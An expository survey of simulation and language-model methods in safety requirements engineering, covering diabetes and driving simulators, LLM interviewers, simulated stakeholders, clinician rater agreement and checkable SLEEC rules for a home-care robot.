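In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of software that controls insulin. The acceptance covers only tests done before trials in people. According to *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors*, each virtual patient is a set of 13 equations for glucose, insulin and glucagon (a hormone that raises blood sugar), with 36 values specific to that patient. The simulator includes 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. *Diabetes Technology* reports that simulating a day of automatic insulin control takes less than two seconds, so a team could test a rule on all 300 patients in about ten minutes.

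Suppose a draft requirement is that an insulin pump stops giving insulin as soon as blood sugar falls below 4 millimoles per litre. A simulated pump could meet this requirement, but some virtual patients' blood sugar would still fall to a dangerous level, because people with type 1 diabetes usually receive insulin under the skin, where it keeps working for hours. The team would learn that the pump has to act on a forecast instead of waiting for a low reading.

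Simulation also lets a team create faults that would be dangerous to try on people. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* mentions lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures, meals not reported to the system, and mistakes in counting carbohydrates.

Good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in people. *Diabetes Technology* recommends using the simulator to test extreme situations and rule out poor designs. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system* reports that the 2008 version underestimated low blood sugar, one of the most serious hazards of insulin treatment. The developers corrected this in 2013, but until then an insulin limit could have looked safer in the simulator than it was.

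*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that both of those versions also produced the same blood sugar curve for a given meal at breakfast and at dinner, and left out the natural rise in blood sugar around dawn. They were therefore a poor test of any requirement about overnight insulin. In *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) added variation over the day, which they described as an extension from "single-meal" to "single-day" scenarios. The simulator still did not include exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, although another research group has built virtual patients who exercise, using data from 20 real people.

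Researchers disagree about how far simulation can replace animal tests. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* states that nobody had used animals to design diabetes control algorithms since 2008. But *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* argues that a simulation can't include every disturbance a device will meet, and that tests in living animals should still come before human trials.

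The number of virtual patients matters too. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* tests a learned insulin controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual children. As in a small user trial, a group this small would probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in 100. Even a much larger group won't help if the simulator's equations can't produce the reaction.

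The intensive-care pump would need a different simulator. Its patient has type 2 diabetes and sepsis, receives insulin through a vein, and may also be receiving steroids and drugs mixed in sugar solution. The US regulator's decision does not cover whether the existing equations suit such a patient.

A model of the body also leaves out the nurse. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned review of simulations that model clinical work, including patients, staff and limited resources. The review excludes glucose control, but the same technique could test the draft handover requirement, under which the pump alerts the nurse in charge if nobody responds within five minutes. The team could simulate a night shift with too few nurses and count how often both nurses are busy. The result would depend on realistic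 task times, which the team would have to get by observing a ward.

### How closely simulation matches reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. A simulator that is easier than real driving creates false confidence, so a team may keep a requirement that is too weak. If the simulator is harder, it creates false alarms, and the team may tighten a requirement that was already good enough.

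The most common check, used in 132 of the studies, compares matching situations in simulation and reality. Researchers most often measured what the sensors detected (107 studies) or how the car moved (96). Only 34 studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee agreement on another. For example, more realistic images may not change how a car drives, but a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time.

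In the worked example, the car travelling at 80 km/h needs 46.4 metres to stop and has 50. If the simulator understates the braking distance by 12%, the real car needs 51.2 metres and hits the pedestrian. When a requirement passes by a small margin, the result is therefore reliable only if the simulator models braking accurately.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a small model car on an indoor track with a simulated copy. The study tested two driving systems, one using a camera and the other using LiDAR, which measures distances with light. It also tested mixed reality, which added virtual objects to the real car's sensor data. A failure meant hitting an obstacle or leaving the road.

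| Test | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera system, difficult obstacles | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation was wrong in both directions. To find out why, the team repeated the LiDAR test but gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles, and found that the simulator had failed to reveal errors in perception. With the true positions, there were no failures in eight simulated runs or eight real ones, and the average difference between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25.

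Supplying the true positions is much like using a simulated detector that meets its requirements, because in both cases the simulator doesn't have to produce realistic sensor data. A simulator that is too crude to test a real detector may therefore be good enough to test the detector's requirements. However, the evidence comes from only one model car and a few runs. The simulator also still has to reproduce the car's motion accurately. The simulated car's braking distance was about 12% too short on average, although it varied by more than that between runs, and its left turns were much too tight.

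According to the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, allows idealised perception in its virtual tests but also requires physical checks. A good result in a virtual test with idealised perception is evidence of how the car reacts to a pedestrian it has detected, but not of whether it would detect one.

### Which failures could happen, and which are acceptable

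A search can find only failures that its grammar can describe. Two sizes of pedestrian, two directions, two distances, two kinds of clothing and two kinds of weather give 32 combinations. A team could run each one 10,000 times without ever simulating a wheelchair. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, two of the cars didn't slow down for a black outfit with reflective strips, which the categories "bright" and "dark" don't cover. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect teams to keep extending the grammar. Ideas for what to add can come from road data, accident reports, hazard analyses such as STPA, and people who know the place.

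Industry has no reliable way to tell when the scenarios are sufficient. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners from nine companies that work on automated driving. The practitioners described ways to add scenarios, such as combining road data with AI-generated situations, but no established method for deciding whether the collection was complete or realistic enough. One warned that automatically generated dangerous scenarios can be unlike anything that happens in traffic.

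Stakeholders can help judge which failures are plausible. Suppose the search finds that a car travelling at 50 km/h hits a child who runs out from between parked vehicles 10 metres ahead. The developers might call this failure spurious, because no car could stop in that distance at that speed. A teacher at a nearby school might explain that children do this most afternoons. The failure would then be valid, and the car would need a lower speed limit near the school. With the brakes in the worked example, it could stop in 9.1 metres from 30 km/h. If developers alone decide which operating conditions are in scope, they can exclude those that produce awkward failures.

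Whether a failure is acceptable is a separate judgement. Gentle braking at low confidence may save children but also throw standing bus passengers off balance. The simulator can estimate how often each would happen, but not how many falls are acceptable to prevent one collision. Hawkins and colleagues observe that society has often left such judgements to an accountable person, such as a driver or doctor. When a learned component takes over, developers and domain experts have to agree on a threshold during design. A practitioner interviewed by Song and colleagues struggled to define "safe enough" even with a structured safety argument, and the interviews produced no general solution.

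Stakeholders can contribute without reading a grammar. A team can replay a failed run and ask them whether it could happen where they live or work, what is missing from the scene, and what they would want the system to do. Nurses watching a simulated insulin pump might notice that the simulation never includes a patient's feeding stopping without someone entering the change into the pump. The team would then have to add that event and retest every requirement that had passed without it.

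## Can language models conduct the interviews or stand in for the stakeholders?

Interviews and simulation sessions take nurses away from the ward, so developers have good reason to look for help from language models. A model can ask the interview questions, search the transcript for requirements, or answer in the nurse's place. The information still comes from a person in the first two cases, but not in the third.

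### Interviews led by a chatbot

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o interview people about software they wanted. They tried a three-sentence prompt, which told the model to act like a real interviewer, and a long prompt with published advice on interviewing. The interviewees in the 33 interviews were mainly computer science students. Each read a role description, then played someone who needed booking software for a hair and nail salon or for three ski resorts.

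The researchers drew up a list of requirements from the role descriptions, eight for the salon and twelve for the resorts. With the short prompt, the chatbot fully elicited 61% of them and partly elicited another 13%, for the paper's headline total of 73.7%. It did worse on this measure with the long prompt. Participants also rated the interviews for common mistakes, such as vague questions and missed topics. The chatbot made about as many mistakes as human interviewers had made in 18 interviews from an earlier study, but those interviewers were students with some training, so the comparison is weak evidence about professional analysts.

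GPT-4o is now old, so a current model would probably score higher. The test would still be easy, because the interviewee had just read a sheet containing every answer. No such sheet exists for an intensive care unit, so nobody could calculate the same percentage for the insulin pump interviews. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a project that traced requirements for a company's HR chatbot from stakeholders' accounts to the design, but notes that comparative evidence of the elicitation's completeness is still lacking.

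Some of the chatbot's helpful habits would cause problems in safety work. When one interviewee couldn't describe how a customer would make a booking, the chatbot wrote out the steps itself. If a nurse were unsure what happens to the insulin when feeding stops, the chatbot might supply a textbook answer and the nurse might accept it. The transcript would then contain work-as-imagined, with apparent confirmation from someone who does the job. The chatbot also ended interviews early when people seemed short of time, sometimes without asking who else it should talk to.

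*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the interviewing model a tree of topics called an experience ontology. A language model builds most of the tree from descriptions of earlier websites. The tree runs from broad aspects such as interaction, through functions such as search, to details such as sorting rules. At each turn, the interviewing model asks about the detail that seems most relevant among those that haven't come up yet.

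The team tested the agent on 101 website projects, each with requirements that the opening description left out, and a simulated user answered the questions. The agent, running on GPT-5.1, uncovered 69% of the hidden requirements, compared with 52% for the best rival and 39% for the short LLMREI prompt. GPT-5.1 on its own found only 13%, and adding the tree raised this to 41%. Knowing what to ask about seems to have mattered a lot, as it did for the inexperienced analysts who did well with a structured interview. The tree came from the same collection of websites as the test projects, though, so the gain might be smaller for an unusual product. Six students also played the salon and ski-resort roles and rated the agent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the best rival.

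A tree for infusion pumps could include a branch on the fluid that carries each drug, so the agent would ask every nurse about dextrose. But the agent saves time by dropping a branch when the user rejects it. If a nurse replied that feeding isn't an issue with this pump, the agent might never ask about vomiting. In a safety interview, though, a firm "no" can be a reason to ask about a particular night when something went wrong.

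A model can also suggest questions to a human interviewer. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, recorded 14 interviews with people who use apps to find flats, restaurants, hiking trails or clinics. They had GPT-4o write the next question at 20 points in the conversations. Raters found its questions no worse than the interviewers' own for relevance, clarity and informativeness. In a second experiment, raters preferred the model's questions when the prompt named a common interviewing mistake to avoid. No interviewee answered the model's questions, so the study doesn't show whether those questions would have brought out anything new.

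### Finding requirements in transcripts

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) used 12 transcripts of real interviews, each about an hour long, in which staff of the cybersecurity company eSentire described their work. The paper's tool, LENS, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, first extracted the requirements that people had stated, then inferred others from the transcripts and a list of the company's software.

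A researcher had already listed the stated requirements, and company experts had checked the list. At its best setting, LENS extracted 22 requirements. It found everything on the list (a recall of 100%), and 73% of what it extracted was correct (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.73 × 1 ÷ 1.73 = 0.844

These percentages imply that the list had only about 16 requirements. If LENS missed one requirement in six on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 16. The team also used the same transcripts to choose the best of four settings, which slightly inflates the score.

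In about two-thirds of the errors, someone had described a manual task and LENS turned this into a request to automate it. The intensive-care nurse who said "I don't spend ten minutes just looking at my pumps" was also describing a manual task. A tool that makes this error could easily produce "As a nurse, I want automatic pump checks", although those checks are a chance to look at the patient. LENS also mistook questions like "that's automated now, right?" for requests.

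Two company experts rated the 104 inferred requirements, and on average judged that 75% would save time. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One inferred requirement was to transcribe staff's calls and analyse them for quality so that a team leader wouldn't have to listen to them, though the staff might object. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't yet cover whether a requirement is ethical, lawful or acceptable to stakeholders. It doesn't cover safety either, and a requirement can save time by removing a useful check.

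LENS links every requirement to the transcript words it came from and their timestamp, so an analyst can check a doubtful one in a minute. Missed requirements are harder to catch because someone has to read the whole transcript to notice them.

### Interviews with invented people

Elicitron replaces the interviewee as well. Ataei, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitron*, designed it for product development and used GPT-4-Turbo throughout.

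1. The model invents users, with a name, a description and a reason for including each one.
2. Each simulated user imagines using the product and describes every step as an action, an observation and a challenge.
3. The model answers interview questions as that user, with the imagined experience in its prompt.
4. Another prompt extracts the user's needs and decides which are latent, meaning needs that people have but don't readily express. Human experts supply the criteria and examples.

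The invented users were more varied when the model generated all 20 from one prompt, because it could take account of those it had already written. Ataei and colleagues report that Elicitron found more latent needs than interviews with people did, but the count doesn't show how many of those needs real users have. For the insulin pump, a simulated nurse might complain that the touchscreen doesn't respond to gloved fingers, which would be worth checking and would take a real nurse only seconds to confirm or rule out.

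*Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM Research pipeline for finding disagreements about risk between stakeholders. It was applied to AI for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. GPT-4o listed up to nine kinds of stakeholder for each, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The pipeline then described the system from each stakeholder's position, reworded the description in six ways, and had a language model choose the relevant risks from IBM's catalogue. It kept a risk for a stakeholder only if the risk appeared for every rewording that produced any risks at all. If it kept a risk for one stakeholder but not for another, it recorded a conflict and generated rules to explain it. For example, one stakeholder might see no risk if a human always reviews the decision, while another sees a risk despite the review.

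| System | Risks | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 30 | 20 (66%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 47 | 10 (21%) |

No surgeon, patient or driver took part. The strict rule can also produce conflicts when the simulated stakeholders don't differ. Suppose the model treats nine stakeholders exactly alike and has an independent 98% chance of naming a particular risk for each rewording. All nine keep the risk only if it appears in all 54 rewordings, which has a probability of 0.98⁵⁴, or about 34%. The pipeline would report a conflict the other 66% of the time. Yadav and colleagues describe the rule as a design choice that others can relax. Until someone asks real surgeons and patients about the same risks, the conflicts are best treated as questions to put to them.

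### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, compared simulated people's responses with the results of 15 published studies on security and privacy. They turned the studies into 30 tests, created personas with suitable ages, education and incomes, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the simulated results matched the human ones. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones from the same family, and newer models were only slightly better.

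The scores on the 11 behaviour tests are hard to interpret because the published formula gives higher scores to larger effects in the right direction, regardless of the size of the human effect. A simulation that shows no effect scores 50. One that exactly reproduces a 1.4-fold difference scores about 54, and one that inflates it to a hundredfold difference scores 100. The four attitude tests, which are easier to interpret, averaged about 66, which corresponds to simulated answers roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation away from the real ones.

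Answers to one question, whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, show what could go wrong in a safety interview. When the personas described the person's views on the subject of the test, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the most careful answer, and only one mentioned not having the equipment. When the personas described a general attitude to privacy, the answers varied more, and 125 simulated people mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. Similarly, a simulated nurse could say that she double-checks every dose because the protocol requires it, and leave out the nights when nobody does, which a hazard analyst needs to know about.

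Personas written for the specific test did better on behaviour, however. In one test, people were expected to give their real names more often when a website linked to a privacy policy. Nearly all the general personas gave false information whether or not there was a link. Among the specific personas, the share giving false information fell from 100% to 21% when the link was present. A developer without human data cannot know which kind of persona to use.

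Simulated people also tend to agree with each other. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed agents on their opinions and their openness to persuasion, then paired them for conversations on topics from soft drinks to taxes. A language model rated each pair's final agreement from 1 to 5. The agents seemed to behave like people, in that average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs with opposite ones. But agents with opposite opinions agreed slightly more when they were told to take a firm stance, and pairs who shared a dislike scored only 2.6, compared with 4.8 for pairs who shared a liking.

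The study used nine open models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. The model that rated agreement may also have misclassified shared criticism as disagreement. Even so, if a simulated nurse, pharmacist and manager all accept a requirement in a workshop, that is weak evidence that real people in those roles would.

Long conversations cause another problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Every four turns, the same four models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

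| Treatment during the conversation | Average score at the first rating | At the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| A short reminder to stay in character, at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The full persona again, at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instructions on the specific behaviour that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 |

There were no real students for comparison, and a person might also mention fewer difficulties as a conversation goes on, but a fall from 27.5 to 7.6 is still large. A simulated nurse who starts the interview exhausted and constantly interrupted might sound calm and attentive by the end.

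Simulated groups also vary too little. Mooney and colleagues cite studies in which simulated populations matched average opinions but varied far less than real ones, and in which models gave "flattened" portrayals of identity groups. Marketing teams often want an average, but only a few people may know about a hazard. If one real nurse in ten knows about a problem, 50 randomly chosen nurses will almost certainly include someone who does. Fifty nurses simulated by one model may all lack that knowledge, in which case simulating more wouldn't help.

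### When the same model asks, answers and marks

The risk is greater when one model, or several from the same family, plays every part. Suppose an insulin pump has 20 important hazards and the model can describe 14 of them. It asks about those 14 as the interviewer and confirms them as the nurse. When it then judges the interview without an outside list of hazards, it finds nothing missing. The interview scores 100%, although it covered only 70% of the hazards.

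Jin and colleagues avoided some of this because people wrote the hidden requirements for each website. The simulated user is still an unusually good interviewee, since it presumably answers from the complete specification, while a real client may never have thought about the question. Leins and colleagues used the same four models as students and as judges. The judges agreed closely, but they could all be wrong in the same way about what ADHD sounds like.

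Mixing models from different companies helps only up to a point, since they learn from much of the same text. A better check is to compare the models' answers with those of real people. A team could interview ten nurses, keep the transcripts unpublished so that no model has trained on them, and put the same questions to simulated nurses. The team would then count how many of the hazards named by the real nurses also appeared in the simulation. Other ward staff could judge the hazards that only the simulation produced, without knowing where they came from.

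### Simulated and real people on the same risks

The closest work to such a test is *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), which is about companion chatbots. It started from standard lists of stakeholders in an AI system, such as developers, users and regulators. A language model played each stakeholder and suggested who else mattered for a companion chatbot. Each simulated stakeholder then saw the risks suggested by its neighbours in a network and added its own. The method gave a higher rank to stakeholders, such as a parent, who connected otherwise separate groups.

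For comparison, 45 AI practitioners had listed 244 risks in eight workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched anything the simulated stakeholders or the simpler prompting methods produced, though a longer list of generated risks might have matched more.

Zhou and colleagues also report that their network produced more novel risks than simpler methods. The ratings behind this claim seem to cover only risks that matched a practitioner's, so they can't show whether the simulated stakeholders had good ideas that practitioners missed. The simulated parent's warning that a chatbot could hold back a child's social development received the highest novelty score, yet the paper notes that earlier research had described this harm.

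A second experiment tested whether the generated risks help people think of more. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams. Five teams started from the practitioners' risks and six from the same number of generated ones. Every team then repeatedly asked what would happen next. The teams that started from generated risks came up with more risks, particularly ones affecting society or arising from how people interact with chatbots. Eleven teams is a small sample, and counting risks doesn't show how many are real, but this is the best evidence so far that generated risks can be a useful starting point.

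The study still doesn't compare simulated stakeholders with their real counterparts. The practitioners used companion chatbots themselves, but most were AI professionals or researchers, and no real parent checked the simulated parent's output. Most of the other evidence is even less directly about safety requirements.

| Study | Subject | Who supplied the stakeholders' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Korn and colleagues | Booking software | Students playing roles |
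| Jin and colleagues | Websites and booking software | A simulated user, then six students playing roles |
| Shen and colleagues | Apps for finding places | Real users |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Saving time in a cybersecurity team | Real staff |
| Ataei and colleagues | Product design | A language model |
| Yadav and colleagues | Risks of AI in medicine, driving and fraud detection | A language model |
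| Zhou and colleagues | Risks of companion chatbots | A language model, for comparison with practitioners |

The first five rows concern ordinary products, and the last two risks that nobody has yet turned into safety requirements and tested. No published study seems to ask both real and simulated clinicians about the hazards of the same device. *Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* comes closest to the hospital setting, and suggests that models may be better at drafting requirements for people to build on than at imitating experts.

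*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) simulates nuclear control-room teams and compares the results with records of past accidents. It criticises earlier simulations in safety-critical fields for lacking such a systematic comparison. However, a model's training data may include accounts of a well-known accident. Reproducing what the operators did would then partly test memory, and wouldn't show that the model could anticipate a new accident.

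### Rehearsing an interview

Many supporters of simulated stakeholders don't propose to replace real ones. They point out that a team can generate 20 perspectives in minutes, including those of people it would never have thought to invite, and can practise its questions before taking up half an hour of a nurse's time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, studied this kind of practice with 21 researchers who use interviews. Each tried out questions on simulated participants, whose profiles drew on published research, and then revised the questions.

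Several researchers found gaps in their study plans by reading simulated answers. One had asked users of a food-delivery app how they choose a meal, and realized from a simulated answer that the question assumed they already knew what they wanted. Another noticed that none of the answers about AI agents mentioned accountability, and added a question about the designers' responsibility. A third had planned to recruit people who use AI and decided to include some who avoid it. The same exercise might have helped with the insulin pump scenario, in which nothing ever went wrong. If 20 simulated nurses had discussed it without mentioning a blocked line or a false reading, someone might have added a failure before the first real interview.

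Nine of the 21 researchers were also concerned that the simulated participants were too easy to interview. One said the answers "covered everything", which left no reason to ask a follow-up and could make a weak question look good. A researcher who works with deaf people found the language too sophisticated to practise rephrasing. Another ignored a surprising theme because it came from an AI, although the same remark from a person would have deserved a follow-up. The researchers' views of how their questions had improved only partly matched the actual changes.

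Some also worried that they would take the generated themes into real interviews and hear what they expected to hear. An interviewer could reduce this risk by first asking a nurse to describe the last shift on which an infusion went wrong, and only then showing the model's list of hazards. For each item, the interviewer would ask whether the nurse had seen it happen, and when. A nurse who answers "I suppose that could happen" has only agreed with the list, and the analyst should record that separately from an event the nurse remembers.

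## Who should be asked, and what if they disagree?

Even a skilled interviewer learns only what the interviewees know. Teams use different criteria to choose interviewees, and each criterion leaves someone out.

| Ground for choosing | Question the team asks | Who this finds for the insulin pump | Who it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Who uses, builds or regulates the pump? | Nurses, doctors, pharmacists, developers, regulators | Relatives and others with no official role |
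| Exposure to harm | Who could the pump injure, and who would take the blame? | Patients, the nurse on duty | The technician who could spot a fault |
| Power to act | Who can stop the pump, repair it or change how the ward uses it? | Senior nurses, technicians, managers | Patients |

The pump study recruited mainly by role. Its list of participants gives each person's job but not their shift, so it doesn't show whether anyone represented the night staff. The list includes an equipment manager, but nobody whose listed job is to clean or repair pumps. Former patients spoke for current ones, since a sedated patient can't give an interview. But this leaves out patients who died, and those who survived may remember little of the days when they were most ill. Relatives and incident records could supply some of the missing information.

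Bystanders are easy to miss because they never buy the product. A carmaker that recruits interviewees from its customer list may never speak to a wheelchair user who crosses the road in front of its cars.

Professionals often stand in for the people affected. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. Twelve clinicians contributed to the design, a language model played the teenagers, and clinicians judged how realistic it sounded. No teenager checked the model's messages. Teenagers could have read the milder conversations, though there are good reasons to keep them away from those about suicide.

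### Different groups, different risks

In the pump interviews, patients worried about losing human contact. An intensive-care nurse worried that the pump would miss signs that don't appear in the numbers, saying "You know just by looking at somebody". The same nurse said relatives might wonder what a nurse was doing if the pumps adjusted themselves. Some developers feared that people would distrust AI because it was unfamiliar and they didn't understand how it worked, and one asked who would own the clinical data and pay for it.

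Developers working alone might therefore write requirements about public information and data contracts, but none about bedside care. The evidence is limited, because three of the four groups had only four or five members and Sujan and colleagues don't count how many people in each group raised each risk. The groups' views also overlapped, since people in all four thought AI could reduce errors.

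### How often clinicians agree about chatbots

Disagreement within a profession is easier to measure because several people can rate the same reply. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 chatbot replies to people in serious mental-health situations. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

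Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa depends on how often each clinician calls a reply desirable. If each does so half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa is 0.24 ÷ 0.50, or 0.48. If each does so 80% of the time, chance agreement is 68% and kappa is only 0.19. OpenAI's announcement gives only the raw agreement rate, so either kappa is possible.

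Agreement between raters varies widely in newer studies. At the low end, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. The reliability of the ratings, roughly the share of their variation that comes from the replies and not from the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on replies about ADHD, though the gap was only about 0.14 points.

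Clinicians sometimes agree closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Any two clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.77 on a measure similar to kappa. In the SAFE-Teen study, at least two of three clinicians chose the same category for 612 of 658 judgements (93%), but most of these judgements were about whether a criterion applied at all.

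Clinicians also disagree about how urgent a case is, even before a chatbot replies to it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated written cases, and pairs of them agreed 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50.

### When expert opinion is the standard

Suppose a chatbot is required to give replies that a clinician would consider desirable. If clinicians agree 74% of the time, a second clinician would reverse about one verdict in four. A better automatic grader can't fix this, because it gives one verdict per reply and can at best match the majority. If every reply splits clinicians about 85 to 15, the best possible grader matches a randomly chosen clinician 85% of the time. If clinicians are unanimous on about half the replies and evenly split on the rest, that figure falls to 75%. A 95% target would be unreachable in either case.

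The choice of clinician can also decide the result. One of the eight scales in the study by Jafari and colleagues measured how well a reply stayed within the limits of what an AI should do. Psychiatrist C gave 92% of replies a 2, while psychiatrist A used 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, almost every reply would fail if C rated it and pass if A did. When A gave a 4, C nearly always gave a 2, and the average of 3 matched neither psychiatrist's score.

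Interviews revealed why A and C disagreed. C gave high marks only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if it didn't claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. These are two different requirements, and a tester could check either one. The team has to choose one or require both before anyone starts rating.

Bentley and colleagues' rating form broke the judgement in advance into 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot offered a suitable crisis service, which probably helps to explain the better agreement. But all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric, so the result shows that they could apply it consistently, not that it is right. In their most common disagreement, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale. This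 can happen when two people differ about only one item, because a single harmful item is enough for the worst rating.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to let one person decide. Lyu and colleagues describe two clinicians who wrote mental-health rules and had agreed beforehand to defer to the more experienced of them, which settled 52 of their 94 reference items. This is quick, but it makes one person's judgement the standard. Lyu and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with the other clinician's labels and found that no conclusion changed direction. Any team that defers to a senior colleague could run the same check.

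A team can instead give priority to the people most exposed to harm. For the mammography robot, this might mean that a patient's request to stop always overrides the radiographer's wish to finish the image. The rule is harder to apply when two groups are exposed. Hard braking may protect a child in the road but injure a standing bus passenger, and neither has an obvious claim to priority.

Negotiation suits conflicts where each side can give something up. Nurses who want fewer alarms and doctors who want earlier warnings might accept an early on-screen message, followed by a sound only if the patient gets worse. The agreement would still need testing, because a compromise that everyone accepts in a meeting can fail on the ward.

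A cautious default settles uncertain cases by assuming the worst. Lyu and colleagues' program does this when it can't tell from a message whether, for example, someone is in crisis. They tested it on 500 borderline prompts that most of a group of safety models had classified as harmless. It blocked 80 of the replies, but would have blocked only 24 if it had treated uncertain facts as no cause for concern. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have required 431 reviews. The two clinicians saw these numbers and kept the cautious default, but there is no evidence that it catches crises the alternatives would miss.

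Blocking a reply can do harm too. Psychiatrist B in the study by Jafari and colleagues warned that a "safe" reply can be "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". With an insulin pump, there may be no cautious option if the sensor fails, because stopping the insulin endangers one patient and continuing it endangers another.

### Rules that a solver can check

People can also disagree without noticing, because each of their rules looks reasonable alone. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules state how an autonomous system should respond to particular situations, and are meant to expose such conflicts. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) credits the idea to Townsend and colleagues.

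Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain how a team writes one. It starts with a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy. It then picks something observable to represent the principle, such as the person's agreement, and links this to something the system can do, such as recognising speech. Their example is a robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define its tasks. Here are two of its rules, with simplified names:

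```
R2  when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes
R3  when PersonOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
    unless (not personAgrees) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
```

The line that begins with "unless" is an exception. If the person doesn't agree to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes.

Suppose the person falls at 14:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 14:01. R2 requires a call by 14:03, but R3 forbids one until 14:04. More generally, let the alarm sound s minutes after the fall and the robot call c minutes after it:

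- R2 requires s ≤ c ≤ s + 2
- R3 requires c > 4

If s is 2 or less, no value of c satisfies both. A solver, software that searches for solutions to logical constraints, can find this conflict automatically. It translates the rules into logic and searches for a series of events after which nothing the robot does can satisfy them all.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. If the fall comes first, R2's deadline is then at least a minute after the ban ends. But this weakens the person's refusal in every fall, even without smoke, because nothing forbids the call after one minute. Keeping the four-minute ban and lifting it when the alarm sounds would respect the refusal for longer. A solver can check both versions for conflicts, but the people who will live with the robot are better placed to choose between them.

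A second check showed that R3 also fails people who can't speak. Someone who is unconscious can't agree to a call, so the exception applies and the robot doesn't summon help. Under the repaired rule, the robot respects a refusal only if the person is responsive. The robot therefore needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts.

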